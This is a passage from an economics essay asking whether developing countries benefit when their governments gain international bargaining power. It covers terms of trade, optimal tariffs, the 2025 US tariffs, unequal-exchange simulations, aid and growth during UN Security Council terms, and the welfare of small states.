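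The rivalry may not last either. The United States and China are negotiating a longer-term trade deal, and if relations improved, they would have less reason to outbid each other. If an American-led bloc outgrew the rest of the world, as Davidson thinks it could, China's offers might be worth little by comparison. Developing countries would then lose their main alternative to the American bloc while their own share of world output shrank.

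## Whether bargaining power raises incomes through trade

Trade is the most direct way for bargaining power to make people richer. A government with bargaining power might get foreign buyers to pay more for its country's exports, get suppliers to charge less for imports, or persuade a larger country to keep its tariffs low. Higher export prices and lower import prices both improve a country's terms of trade (the price of its exports relative to that of its imports), so the same shipment of copper pays for more medicine, fuel and machinery.

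Suppose a country's exports are worth 30% of GDP and their price rises by 10%, while the country sells the same quantity and import prices don't change. Its purchasing power rises by

0.30 × 10% = 3% of GDP

If imports are also worth 30% of GDP and their price rises by 10% too, the gain disappears. The 3% gain recurs every year for as long as the export price stays high, but it doesn't make the economy grow faster unless someone invests it. Real GDP also excludes the gain, because it doesn't measure how much a country's output can buy abroad.

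The assumption of a fixed quantity matters a great deal. The price of cobalt more than doubled after the Congo restricted its exports, but the Congo was also selling less. If a price doubles and the quantity sold halves, export revenue stays the same, although the country saves the cost of mining the other half and can still sell that ore later.

Households may get part of the extra 3% as higher wages in mines and on farms, or as clinics and schools if the government taxes the exporters. A stronger currency also makes imported goods cheaper for everyone, but it makes the country's other exports harder to sell. If the export is a food such as rice, families in the cities pay more for it. If a foreign company owns the mine and keeps half of the extra revenue, national income rises by only 1.5%.

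### What a large importer can gain from tariffs

A large importer can use its size to push down the prices it pays. A tariff makes imports more expensive, so people buy fewer of them, and foreign suppliers who can't easily sell elsewhere cut their prices. The importing country loses something because its people buy and produce less efficiently, but it pays foreigners less for everything it still imports. The tariff that leaves it best off is called the optimal tariff. In the simplest model,

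optimal tariff = 1 ÷ elasticity of foreign supply

The elasticity is the percentage by which suppliers reduce their sales to the country when the price they receive falls by 1%. If it is 2, the optimal tariff is 50%. If suppliers can sell everything elsewhere at the same price, the elasticity is infinite and the optimal tariff is zero. A very small importer such as Mali is probably close to this case for most goods.

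Economists long doubted that the argument mattered outside the largest countries. *Optimal Tariffs* (Broda, Limão and Weinstein, 2007) tested it on 15 countries whose tariffs were not constrained by the World Trade Organization (WTO), including China, Ecuador and Algeria. The typical country's tariffs were about 9 percentage points higher on goods where it had medium or high market power than on goods where it had little. Without this extra tariff, foreign exporters of those goods would have received prices about 5% to 9% higher, or 17% to 25% higher when selling to China.

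Importers had much less power over commodities than over specialised manufactured goods, presumably because a copper producer can find another buyer more easily than a maker of custom parts. A country that moves from mining into manufacturing may therefore become more exposed to its customers' tariffs even as it gets richer.

Broda and colleagues also found that US tariffs on a few countries outside the WTO system were 21 to 27 percentage points higher on goods where the United States had market power, but they found no clear effect on the tariffs it set under WTO rules. The rules therefore seem to have given weak exporters some protection that they could not have bargained for alone, so their weakness would hurt them more if large economies stopped following the rules.

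Ossa (2014), in *Trade Wars and Trade Talks with Data*, estimated how much such tariffs are worth, using a model that divides the world into seven economies. Each row below shows the changes in real income if one economy sets its optimal tariffs and nobody retaliates.

| Economy setting its optimal tariffs | Its own gain | Average loss to the others |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.3% | 0.9% |
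| European Union | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| China | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| India | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Brazil | 1.1% | 0.1% |

India gains almost as much as China, but its tariffs harm other countries much less. If AI made frontier economies much larger relative to the rest, their tariffs would probably hurt other countries more. A loss of 0.9% is close to a 1% fall in income, which would be a very large harm by Coefficient Giving's valuation. However, Ossa's average includes rich economies, and most developing countries are merged into a single "rest of the world". The losses are also less than half as large if buyers can switch suppliers more easily than the main estimates assume.

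Retaliation would make such tariffs less attractive. In a full trade war, according to Ossa, governments would lose 2.9% on average by their own measure of welfare, which gives extra weight to influential industries. Even without retaliation, some tariffs would hurt the country that imposed them. Raising the US tariff on clothing by 50 percentage points would reduce American welfare by 0.14%, because it would draw workers into an industry with low profit margins, while the same increase on chemicals would raise welfare by 0.17%. That gives clothing exporters such as Bangladesh a little protection, if the American government cares about the loss.

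### The American tariffs of 2025

The tariff increases of 2025 tested whether foreign exporters cut their prices in response to tariffs. The elasticities in *Optimal Tariffs* imply that exporters would absorb about 60% of a tariff on a typical good over which the importer has medium market power. *America's Own Goal* (Hinz, Lohmann and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 25 million shipments worth nearly $4 trillion and found that exporters absorbed only about 4%. NBER's *The Pass-Through of US Tariffs* similarly found that American importers bore 94% of the 2025 tariffs, compared with 80% of those imposed in 2018 and 2019.

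WITA's *Foreign exporters absorbed nearly half of the 2025 US tariff shock* reaches a very different figure by giving more weight to products with more trade. Half of all product codes account for less than 1% of trade, but an unweighted average gives each the same weight as the largest. Weighting by trade is the right way to calculate how much of the tariff foreigners paid in total. The unweighted result may be more relevant for many poor countries, because their firms are often among the small exporters who cannot cut prices.

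Those firms can still suffer badly. According to the trade publication Alchempro, India's exports to the United States fell by up to 24% after the tariff increase of August 2025, while their prices hardly changed, so India's terms of trade were no worse. Goods sold to the United States are worth only about 2% of India's GDP, so losing a quarter of those sales would cost about 0.5% of GDP, before counting any goods sold elsewhere instead. The loss would be much larger for a country as dependent on American buyers as Mexico.

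The exporters who did cut their prices have not got the money back. The US government is refunding tariffs it imposed illegally under emergency powers, but the refunds go to American importers. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, points out that this amounts to a partial transfer from foreign exporters to those importers.

### Two centuries of commodity prices

The effects so far are a few percent of income at most. Nievas and Piketty (2025), in *Unequal Exchange and North-South Relations*, argue that even modest price differences can have enormous effects if they last long enough. They assembled trade and payments data for 57 territories covering the whole world from 1800 to 2025.

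European powers built up large foreign assets between 1800 and 1914 without running a significant overall trade surplus. Britain's net foreign assets rose from 3% of GDP in 1800 to 185% in 1914, although it imported far more goods than it exported. Shipping and other services paid for part of the difference, and income from earlier foreign investments paid for most of the rest. Colonial transfers, such as Indian tax revenue sent to Britain, were small by comparison over the whole period, but between 1800 and 1840 they exceeded income from foreign investments and so helped fund the investments that produced the later income.

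Nievas and Piketty then recalculate under two alternative histories. If they remove the transfers and leave trade as it was, Europe is deeply in debt by 1914, and India and Indonesia own large parts of Britain and the Netherlands. If they keep the transfers but raise the price of primary commodities (farm products, fuels and minerals) by 20%, Europe ends up with about three times as much net debt in 1914 as it does without the transfers. They consider 20% modest because it is less than the value of the unpaid forced labour that went into these exports.

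In another set of simulations, poor countries invest all the extra money in education and other human capital, and rich countries pay for it by consuming less. If there are no colonial transfers and commodity prices are 20% higher from 1800 onward, income per person in sub-Saharan Africa reaches about €8,000 today instead of €3,000, and Latin America keeps up with Europe. If the poorest countries instead get 30% better terms on everything they trade, nearly all regions end up close to the income of the richest.

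The African result depends on compounding. An extra 0.44 percentage points or so of annual growth over 225 years would have raised income today from €3,000 to €8,000. Nievas and Piketty assume that in the poorest countries, investing another 1% of GDP in education adds about 0.2 points to annual growth, so this would have required an extra 2.2% of GDP a year. If people had consumed half of that money instead, income today would be roughly €4,900.

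Keller (2026), in *Terms of Trade and North-South Relations*, applies the same method to the years from 1962 to 2025 and separates fuels, minerals and farm products. Minerals rose in price by about 500% over the period, less than the 700% rise in prices generally, while fuel prices rose far more. Keller asks what would have happened if mineral exporters had organised themselves as OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, did in the 1970s. These are the results of both papers for sub-Saharan Africa:

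| Source | Change | Foreign wealth in 2025 | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nievas and Piketty | Commodity prices 20% higher since 1970 | 48% of GDP, instead of −42% | Not simulated |
| Nievas and Piketty | Commodity prices 20% higher since 1800, no colonial transfers | Unchanged by assumption | About €8,000, instead of €3,000 |
| Keller | Mineral prices 40% higher | Positive, instead of −43% of GDP | Still falls behind other regions |
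| Keller | Mineral prices 400% higher | Not reported | Starts to approach middle-income levels |
| Keller | Mineral prices follow fuel prices | 1,400% of GDP | About €32,000 |

The foreign wealth and income figures come from separate simulations. A country can't put the same money into foreign assets and its own schools.

The 40% increase does little to close the gap because it affects only minerals and has only about 60 years to compound. Sub-Saharan Africa's net mineral exports are now about 4% of its GDP. If they had been that large throughout, the increase would have brought in 1.6% of GDP a year, and investing all of it would have made incomes about 22% higher by 2025. Incomes would still be far below Europe's, but the gain would be large for people living on €3,000 a year.

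### What the simulations can prove

Calculations like these change one price in the recorded trade, hold nearly everything else fixed and add up the effects. They can show how large a flow of money was and how much larger it could have been at the higher price, but not that anyone could have obtained that price or that weak bargaining power kept the actual price lower.

Buyers would have reacted, for one thing. If a 20% price rise made them buy 10% less, export revenue would rise by 8% rather than 20%:

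1.20 × 0.90 = 1.08

They would also have looked for other suppliers. Indonesia banned exports of unprocessed nickel and bauxite in 2014 to get more of the processing done at home. Keller notes that buyers could easily find bauxite elsewhere, which weakened the ban, while nickel was much harder to replace. OPEC did shift power from Western oil companies to the exporting states, and the price of fuel relative to other commodities rose by 130% in a single year. But oil production was unusually concentrated and demand was growing fast. Coffee growers or copper miners would have found it harder to keep prices up for decades.

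Nievas and Piketty describe their simulations as "merely illustrative and exploratory", yet conclude that unequal development largely results from unequal exchange. The simulations alone can't support such a strong conclusion, because their results depend on the assumption that poor countries would have invested every extra euro productively. Keller's finding about a 40% increase is more informative, because even under assumptions very favourable to the idea that prices matter, the increase would not have put Africa on a path to catch up.

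### Unequal exchange and the productivity reply

*Imperialist appropriation in the world economy* (Hickel, Dorninger and colleagues, 2022) traces the labour, land, energy and materials used to produce goods traded between rich and poor countries, including those used by suppliers further up the chain. Between 1990 and 2015, the global South exported about 13 hours of labour to the North for every hour it got back. The South here means every country that the IMF does not class as an advanced economy, including China and Russia.

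*Unequal exchange of labour in the world economy* (Hickel, 2024) estimates that a net 826 billion hours of labour flowed from South to North in 2021. At Northern wages for equally skilled work, those hours would have cost €16.9 trillion, or about €20 an hour. Southern wages were 87% to 95% lower, so the workers would have earned roughly €1 to €2.70 an hour. Southern workers overall did 90% of the work in the world economy and received 21% of the income.

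These figures show how unequally people are paid, but the South could not have recovered the €16.9 trillion through better bargaining. If clothing workers in Bangladesh earned German wages, clothes would cost far more and people would buy fewer of them. The total also depends heavily on the method. Hickel and colleagues estimate the South's loss in 2015 at $10.8 trillion in Northern prices, while an earlier method based on exchange rates gave $2.1 trillion for the same year. They consider the earlier figure too low and say there is no objectively correct price for labour or resources.

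The usual reply is that an hour of equally skilled work produces less in a poor country, because workers there have fewer machines, worse roads and less reliable electricity. Keller describes a version of this argument by the economists Béla Balassa and Paul Samuelson, in which productivity in export industries largely determines what a country can pay, and other employers have to offer similar wages to attract workers. A barber in Lilongwe may cut hair as fast as one in Seattle but earns much less, because other jobs in Malawi pay so little. Prices are then low across the country without any foreign government forcing them down.

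This explains the barber better than it explains a worker in a modern export factory, who may assemble phones as fast as anyone. The factory can pay low wages because the worker's alternatives are farming or street trading. Low productivity in the rest of the economy therefore weakens workers' bargaining position, and part of the wage gap can reflect both productivity and power. If many poor countries compete to host such factories, most of the benefit goes to the companies that buy the phones and to their customers. A government that got a higher price for the phones might raise wages a little, but it would face the same competition from other countries.

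### Critics who think prices are the wrong place to look

Some critics on the left think Nievas and Piketty pay too little attention to production. INET's *Uneven Development Without Social Relations* argues that they treat colonialism as a pricing problem. By 1800, where their data begin, Britain was already industrialising and dominant, so colonial transfers may have resulted from its dominance more than they caused it. It would then make little sense to imagine removing the transfers and leaving everything else unchanged, since the same power also decided who owned the land and what people grew on it.

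The essay also points out that trade data can mislead about who benefits. When a factory in Vietnam or India ships iPhones to the United States, the phones count as American imports, even though Apple, an American company, profits from them. A country can therefore have a large trade surplus while foreign companies control the most profitable part of the business.

Işıkara and Mokre, in *COOPT, EMPTY, EVISCERATE*, complain that Nievas and Piketty's paper has no real theory of prices beyond bargaining power. They write in the Marxist tradition, which holds that ordinary competition transfers value from poor countries to rich ones because wages and capital per worker differ. On this view, low prices result from competition itself, so better negotiators could not correct them. Their charge that Nievas and Piketty fail to mention Arghiri Emmanuel and Samir Amin, who developed the theory of unequal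 exchange, is wrong about the May 2025 working paper, which cites both.

Both these critics and the economists who stress productivity expect a country to gain more from changing what it produces than from negotiating a better price for what it already sells, though they disagree about almost everything else. The critics would add that powerful countries and companies help decide who gets to produce what. If so, power matters a great deal, and looking only at prices would miss most of its effect.

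### How much of the income gap this explains

Income per person is about €3,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and €40,000 to €50,000 in Europe and North America. In a country with exports worth 30% of GDP, a 10% rise in export prices would raise income per person from €3,000 to €3,090, and even a doubling would raise it only to €3,900. Better prices alone can't close much of the gap, so nearly all of the large effects in these studies come from what countries might have done with the money.

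Under Nievas and Piketty's favourable assumptions, higher commodity prices and the end of colonial transfers would have reduced the gap between Africa and the richest regions from about 15 to 1 to less than 6 to 1. A long history of low prices and colonial transfers could therefore explain a substantial part of Africa's relative poverty, and a larger share of Latin America's, but this is nearer to an upper limit than a best guess. Hickel's figures mostly restate the gap in hours and wages, and don't measure how much of it comes from bargaining power. Differences in productivity probably explain most of the gap today, though colonial rule and past trade policy may have contributed to those differences.

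A future loss of influence could matter even if it explains only part of the gap. Tariffs set by a much larger frontier economy might cost developing countries around 1% of their income, and a lasting fall in export prices could cost some of them several percent. But faster growth in frontier economies could raise demand for copper or cobalt enough to outweigh these losses, even if the exporting governments gained no bargaining power.

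### Whether higher export income reached ordinary people

From the 1750s to the 1770s, Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, was one of the most profitable exporters in the world. Nievas and Piketty cite estimates that plantation owners took about 70% of its GDP. Enslaved people did most of the work, and a higher sugar price would have enriched the owners without giving the workers reason to expect better treatment. Nievas and Piketty similarly warn that higher commodity prices in Africa today might mainly benefit Western and East Asian companies unless the ownership of mines and oilfields also changed.

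Many oil exporters took over foreign companies' operations in the 1970s, so more of the oil revenue went to their own governments, though rulers and their supporters could keep it for themselves. Oil revenue can also strengthen the currency until farms and factories can't compete abroad, and budgets that depend on it are hard to plan because oil prices swing widely.

The Middle East and North Africa has had a fuel surplus worth more than 10% of its GDP for most of the past 60 years. In Keller's data, its foreign wealth is now about 75% of GDP, and it would have been heavily in debt if fuel prices had only kept pace with other prices. But its income per person has roughly followed the world average, which a little more than tripled. In East Asia, which imports much of its fuel and raw materials, income per person rose almost ninefold between 1970 and 2025. The oil exporters might well have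 been poorer without OPEC, and the regional average combines countries as rich as Qatar and as poor as Yemen. Still, the exporters got the kind of price rise simulated for everyone else, and it did not make the region as a whole catch up.

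## Who benefits when a government gains influence

Oil exporters got much higher prices in the 1970s, but their rulers largely decided who received the money. Similarly, a government that gains political influence may spend what it gets from other countries on clinics or on its generals. Comparing influential countries with the rest can't show which is more common, because influential countries are usually richer to begin with. A better test would use countries that gained influence briefly, for reasons unrelated to their citizens' welfare. Temporary seats on the UN Security Council come closest to providing such cases.

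### Two years on the Security Council

Each year, five of the UN Security Council's ten temporary members leave after two-year terms. Regional groups put forward candidates, and the General Assembly approves them by a two-thirds majority. About 80% of these elections are uncontested, partly because countries tend to take turns. Kuziemko and Werker (2006) used this rotation in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* to test whether a seat brings in more foreign aid.

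Countries don't join the UN Security Council at random. Some governments campaign hard for a temporary seat, and large countries win one more often. A country that was becoming more active abroad might win a seat and attract more aid for the same reason. But no temporary member can serve two terms in a row, however prominent it has become, so if aid rises for the term and then falls, growing prominence is an unlikely explanation. Luck affects how much a vote is worth. When Angola and Cameroon sought their seats, they could not have known that they would be on the Council when the United States wanted support for invading Iraq in 2003.

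Kuziemko and Werker used data up to 2001 to compare the aid each developing country received during its terms on the UN Security Council with what it received in other years. On average, American aid rose by 59% and UN aid by 8% during a term. However, the data are consistent with an increase in American aid of anywhere from nothing to about 150%, and the change in UN aid is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

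The evidence is stronger when the years are sorted by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Council. In the third of years with the fewest articles, members got almost no extra American aid. In the third with the most, their American aid rose by nearly 170% and their UN aid by 53%. The UN increase seems to have come mostly from UNICEF, the children's agency, whose directors had all been American.

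The timing also suggests that donors were paying for votes. Aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country's election. It rose in the election year, peaked in the second year of the term, and fell almost to its old level within two years of the country leaving its seat. If a seat had simply drawn attention to a country's poverty, donors would have had the same reason to give after the term ended.

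The sums were small, however. A typical developing country on the Council got an extra $16 million a year from the United States and $1 million from the UN. In important years, it got $45 million and $8 million. In a country of 10 million people, $16 million comes to $1.60 per person. The American figure also includes loans and military aid, so some of it would have done little for ordinary people even if the government had spent it honestly.

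### Growth and freedom during a term

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith studied how citizens fared in countries elected to the UN Security Council. In *Selling Out on the UN Security Council* (2009), published in 2010 as *The Pernicious Consequences of UN Security Council Membership*, they followed members from the year of their election until two years after they left. Income per person grew by an average of 5.2% over those four years, compared with 8.7% in countries not on the Council. The published version describes the 3.5-percentage-point difference as a contraction relative to other countries, but average income per person in member countries still grew.

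Because members might differ from other countries in ways that affect growth, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also compared each new member with the four countries most like it in population, income and level of democracy. The table gives the differences after four years.

| Members compared with similar countries | All members | Democracies | Non-democracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person | −2.5 points | +0.7 points | −5.0 points |
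| Democracy score (0 to 1) | −0.02 | +0.02 | −0.06 |
| Restrictions on the press (0 to 100) | +2.6 | −0.2 | +5.8 |

All three results are statistically significant for non-democracies, and none is for democracies. So there is no sign that a seat made people richer, even in democracies, though the extra aid was probably too small to show up in growth figures.

It is harder to tell whether a Council seat caused slower growth than whether it caused more aid. Aid fell back when countries left the Council, but the growth figures include two years after the term, so they can't be checked in the same way. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that population is the only reliable predictor of which countries win seats, but also that countries that had recently become less democratic were more likely to win one. Most of these cases were African, and they treat the pattern as a coincidence because African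 countries largely take turns. That may be right, but a country whose politics were already getting worse might have grown slowly even without a seat.

The size of the effect is also puzzling. In a non-democracy with a $10 billion economy, a 5% loss of income comes to $500 million a year, about 30 times the usual increase in American aid. Wasting the aid could not have caused a loss that large, so if the seat was responsible, it must have changed how the country was governed.

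### Why a ruler might keep the gains

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith explain the results with selectorate theory, which they helped to develop. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. This coalition may be millions of voters for an elected president, but only a few hundred officers and officials for a military ruler.

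Suppose a leader receives $16 million from abroad. Divided among 1,000 key supporters, it comes to $16,000 each, enough to buy some loyalty. An elected leader who divided it among 4 million voters could give each only $4, and would do better to spend it on something many people can use, such as a road or a vaccination programme.

The theory also offers a reason why the economy suffers. A free press and the freedom to meet help people do business, but they also help people organise against their ruler. A ruler who lives on taxes has to tolerate some of this freedom, because suppressing it would shrink the economy that pays his supporters. Money from outside makes him less dependent on that economy, so he can restrict the press, accept slower growth and still pay his supporters. Citizens may therefore end up worse off even if he steals none of the aid.

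If the theory is right, a loss of influence should harm people less in an autocracy than in a democracy, because a democratic government has more reason to share what it obtains. The effect on citizens also depends on the source of the government's bargaining power. An autocrat can collect royalties on copper and rent from data centres without much cooperation from the population, while tax revenue from call centres and garment factories, which AI threatens, depends on large numbers of people being able to work. A country could therefore become more important to frontier economies while its ruler needed its citizens less.

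The theory also explains why rich democracies pay other governments to cooperate. Their leaders can't buy millions of voters with cash but can please them with a successful foreign policy, so it makes sense to buy cooperation from a ruler who needs cash more. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that citizens of the poorer country also lose because they have to put up with policies they dislike. This argument seems less convincing for Security Council votes, many of which concern distant conflicts. For example, Tanzania's vote on the ceasefire after the 1973 Arab-Israeli war probably made little difference to Tanzanian farmers.

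Bank records provide more direct evidence that elites take aid. The economists Jørgen Juel Andersen, Niels Johannesen and Bob Rijkers compared World Bank payments to highly aid-dependent countries with the deposits that people and companies from those countries held abroad. When a country received more aid, these deposits rose in secretive offshore centres but not in other financial centres. The increase averaged about 7.5% of the aid.

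The 7.5% figure leaves out any aid that officials kept at home or spent, and the records do not identify the owners of the accounts. But it gives no reason to think that elites take nearly all aid. If 7.5% disappeared and the rest paid for useful projects, citizens would still get most of the benefit. Theft alone therefore does not explain the slower growth of non-democracies on the Council.

### Whether aid was to blame

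*Misplaced Blame* (Bashir and Lim, 2013) challenged the idea that aid caused the damage. Bashir and Lim looked only at members whose aid had not risen during their terms. If extra aid were responsible, these countries should have done about as well as similar countries without a seat. They did worse, and the difference was again largest in non-democracies. Bashir and Lim suggested that a seat may make a government less afraid of international sanctions, and therefore freer to adopt harmful policies. Alternatively, the countries that win seats may differ from others in some way that researchers have missed.

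In their reply, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2013) say that aid is only one form of "easy money", along with loans and oil revenue. Nigeria, for example, received less aid after its election to the UN Security Council in 1977, but by 1981 its foreign debt had risen from 4% to 20% of national income, and its income per person had fallen by 19%. Across all countries, they find that a seat was associated with an increase in debt of about 7% of national income, and that debt rose less in members whose aid increased. Some members may therefore have received loans as a favour in place of aid.

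They also object that Bashir and Lim measured changes in aid as percentages. A percentage increase is undefined for a country that previously received nothing, so the comparison drops countries that got their first aid when they joined the Council. This omission matters because about 18% of developing countries outside the Council received no American aid, compared with 9% of those that had just won a seat or were serving.

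This second objection is good. The argument about loans is weaker because slow growth can itself increase debt. If a country owes 60% of its national income and that income turns out 3% lower than it would have been, the ratio of debt to income rises by about 2 percentage points without any new borrowing. The government may then borrow more to replace lost taxes. Many developing countries without a seat also borrowed heavily in the late 1970s. And if any favour can count as easy money, it is hard to find a case that would prove the theory wrong.

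Both sides accept that members did badly, but they disagree about why. If Bashir and Lim are right about sanctions, a seat harms citizens by protecting their government from punishment. If they are right about selection, the seat itself may have done no harm. Either way, the studies don't support the idea that more influence made citizens richer.

Other research suggests that aid given for political reasons does less good. Axel Dreher, Vera Eichenauer and Kai Gehring found that aid promised during a country's time on the Council raised growth less than other aid. Kuziemko and Werker suggest that if past aid achieved little partly because donors were buying support, aid chosen for its effect on poverty might achieve more. Influence may therefore help a government attract more aid, but help less in attracting the most useful kind.

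### Fewer military disputes

A seat on the UN Security Council may benefit a country by making military disputes less likely. *UN Security Council membership* (Smith and Vreeland, 2023) examined disputes between 1951 and 2014. In an ordinary year, a country had a nearly 6% chance of starting a dispute with a given neighbour, and about the same chance of being the target of one. During a term on the Council, both chances fell to between 3% and 4%. Smith and Vreeland suggest that rivals hesitate to attack a country whose vote powerful states want, and that those states discourage members from starting disputes because they don't want to be drawn in.

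Avoiding a war would help citizens much more reliably than giving their government money. But disputes already become less common in the two years before a country's election, so part of the difference reflects which countries run and how carefully candidates behave. Poor countries become especially peaceful when their turn is near, perhaps because they have the most to gain from the aid. The data also include many minor incidents, such as one in 1967 when a Chilean patrol boat forced an Argentine fishing vessel out of Chilean waters. Preventing such incidents would save few lives, although some disputes grow into wars.

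### Selling a vote and having friends

A temporary seat on the Security Council gives a country very little power to decide anything alone. Kuziemko and Werker cite an index that assigns 19.6% of the Council's voting power to each permanent member and less than 0.2% to each temporary member. The United States still has a reason to pay for a vote it doesn't strictly need. Research cited in *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, by Dreher, Lang and colleagues, finds that a unanimous resolution raises American public support for using force by 6 to 10 percentage points.

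Dreher and colleagues collected 36,550 votes on 2,530 proposed UN Security Council resolutions from 1946 to 2015. They found that temporary members received more American aid and larger loans from the IMF and the World Bank only if they voted with the United States. Friendly governments tended to get aid directly, while less friendly ones got loans from the two institutions, which American voters were less likely to notice.

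American aid to Tanzania rose from $38 million to $116 million when it joined the UN Security Council in 1975. Bangladesh had begun to oppose the United States more often in the General Assembly, and its American aid fell in 1979. But the IMF, which had committed nothing to Bangladesh in 1978, committed $85 million in 1979 and up to $400 million in 1980. Yemen refused to support the use of force against Iraq and lost American aid.

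These governments could trade their votes, but they did not necessarily have much freedom to pursue aims that the United States opposed. If other powers wanted the same votes, a government could choose which one to deal with, but it isn't clear how often that happens. *Strategies of a rising power* (2025) calls the evidence inconclusive on whether China also rewards Council members.

A country whose vote powerful states don't need can also benefit from being friendly with them. Druschke and Nievas identify the quarter of developing countries that signed the most cooperation agreements with the G7 over the previous five years, on matters such as research, student exchanges and the environment. They found that from 2010 to 2023, these countries received 70% of the loans from the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), the World Bank's main lending arm, and 67% of those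 from the IMF.

Druschke and Nievas compare these figures with the countries' shares of the developing world's population, which they put at 52% for the IBRD and 6% for the IMF. The IMF comparison exaggerates the difference. The 6% seems to include only friendly countries that borrowed from the IMF, but it is a share of everyone in the developing world, most of whom live in countries that did not borrow. Comparing friendly borrowers with all borrowers would be fairer and would give a share higher than 6%. The IBRD comparison is more informative, especially without China and India, when friendly countries have 36% of the population and get 69% of the money.

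Friendly countries also borrow more, even after adjusting for the size of their economies and populations. A defence alliance with a G7 member is associated with about 80% more IBRD lending and 177% more IMF lending. Druschke and Nievas warn that this doesn't prove that friendship causes the lending. Governments may seek closer ties because they expect loans, or the same circumstances may lead to both closer ties and more lending.

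To get closer to the cause, they look at elections that replaced a government. When the outgoing government had been close to the G7, IBRD lending ended up about 36% lower than after other changes of government. In that calculation, the gap arose because lending rose after the other changes, while it hardly changed after governments close to the G7 left. When they instead average the five years before and after each election, lending does fall after governments close to the G7 leave. They find no clear effect at the IMF. The test also provides little information about the new governments, some of which may have been just as close to the G7 as the old ones.

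The poorest countries may be less exposed to this favouritism. The International Development Association (IDA), the World Bank's arm for these countries, divides its money mostly by a formula based on performance, population and income. Druschke and Nievas find no consistent link between IDA lending and ties to the G7. In their main comparison they find none for UN spending either, although one appears when they compare each country with its own past. So Mali's access to IDA money probably depends less on its political ties than a middle-income country's access to IBRD loans does.

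This lends some support to the argument that poor countries would lose little, since a friendly government might keep its loans even as its share of world output, and with it much of its own influence, declined. However, it would have to stay friendly to do so. Support can arrive quickly. In September 2025, the US Treasury secretary publicly called Argentina an important partner, and the next day the World Bank announced that it would speed up its assistance to the country. A government without such a friend would have to rely on its own bargaining power, which it might need most during a financial crisis. Loans also have to be repaid, so citizens benefit only if their government uses the money well enough to cover the cost.

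### Outside pressure for rights

In Tax Geek's example of Qatar and the 2022 World Cup, the pressure that helped migrant workers came from abroad. Two years before the tournament, Qatar introduced a minimum wage and let most migrant workers change jobs without their employer's permission. Many came from Nepal and Bangladesh, whose governments could not easily threaten to keep them at home because families there relied on the money they sent back. Foreign publics and organisations could put more pressure on Qatar, which wanted the tournament to improve its reputation.

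Selectorate theory helps explain why pressure from foreign governments might matter most in countries with oil and gas. A ruler who can pay his supporters from oil and gas revenue has little need of his citizens' taxes or votes, so they have few ways to make him change his policies. Foreign governments that buy the oil and gas or protect his borders have more ways to influence him.

But powerful democracies don't always use their leverage this way. American aid to Paraguay nearly doubled in 1968, when the country joined the Security Council under the brutal dictatorship of Alfredo Stroessner. Paraguay then supported sanctions against the white minority government of Southern Rhodesia. Press freedom also tended to decline in non-democracies that won seats, including in years when the United States was rewarding members for their votes. Pressure over rights seems more likely to work when foreign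 voters care about a particular abuse and their government doesn't urgently need a favour.

A repressive government's citizens could therefore benefit if it lost influence and powerful democracies became more willing to criticise it. This fits Bashir and Lim's suggestion that a seat makes governments less afraid of sanctions. AI would have the opposite effect where it gave a ruler something that frontier economies badly needed. The United States might overlook abuses in a country that supplied its copper or hosted its data centres, as it has in countries whose votes it wanted.

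Someone can worry, as Tax Geek does, about democracies becoming weaker without worrying much about poor countries' own governments losing influence. Citizens of a repressive state may lose little when their government's influence declines, and lose more when foreign democracies can no longer press for their rights. China's government generally objects to outside pressure over human rights, so a shift of power from Western democracies to China would probably leave fewer governments willing to apply it. If AI instead made the United States more powerful, the effect on people in repressive states would depend on how much American voters and officials cared about the way those people were treated.

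## Prosperous weak states, and weak states that suffered for it

An elected seat on the Security Council raises a government's influence for only two years, so it is useful to compare countries that have been weak or strong for decades. Some of the weak ones do very well. Costa Rica has had no army since 1948, and its people live to about 81 on average. Russia has thousands of nuclear warheads, a UN veto and a higher average income (over $40,000 a year at purchasing-power parity, compared with roughly $30,000), but its people live to about 73. Mauritius, with about 1.3 million people, is about as rich as Costa Rica. Pakistan has some 250 million people and nuclear weapons, but its income per person is about $6,000, and its people die around six years younger than Mauritians.

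These pairs show that a weak country can prosper, but not that weakness does no harm, since someone arguing the opposite could compare Guinea-Bissau with Germany. A fairer test would use every country with data.

### Small states and large ones

Easterly and Kraay (2000), in *Small States, Small Problems?*, compared 157 countries using averages for 1960 to 1995, and counted as small the 33 whose populations averaged less than a million. Small states had much the same range of incomes as large ones, from about $600 a year in the Comoros to over $18,000 in Qatar, at 1985 prices. But many small states are in poor regions. After adjusting for region, oil exports and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Easterly and Kraay found that small states were about 50% richer than others. Life expectancy was about four years higher, and over 20 fewer children per thousand died before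 age five. Without Bermuda and the Bahamas, two especially rich cases, the income advantage was still nearly 40%.

Small states grew about as fast as large ones, though less steadily. They trade far more for their size, so swings in export and import prices affect them more. Easterly and Kraay estimate that the extra trade added about 0.65 percentage points to their annual growth, while the instability took away about 0.25.

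In *Well-Being in the Small and in the Large*, Rose (2006) plotted the populations of 168 countries against their incomes and found no advantage in being large. The income result held after Rose adjusted for 29 other characteristics of each country. Larger countries also did no better on life expectancy, infant mortality, literacy and schooling, and if anything did slightly worse. Their citizens had significantly weaker political rights and civil liberties. Rose's companion paper, *Size Really Doesn't Matter*, covers 200 countries over forty years and reaches the same conclusion, except that small countries are more open to trade.

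Spolaore and Wacziarg (2002), in *Borders and Growth*, point out that when two countries unite, they gain a larger home market but become less open to everyone else. Foreign customers can therefore substitute for domestic ones, and a factory in Mauritius can produce on a large scale if Europeans are free to buy what it makes. Small size has been harmless while most large economies have been fairly open, but if they closed their markets, small countries would lose much more than India would.

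Small islands are also growing more slowly than other developing economies. The Commonwealth's *Global Economic Developments* forecasts growth of 2.8% a year for small island developing states in 2026 and 2027, compared with about 4% for emerging and developing economies as a whole. China and India account for much of the difference, so this is weak evidence that being small has begun to hurt them.

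### Why size is a poor measure of power

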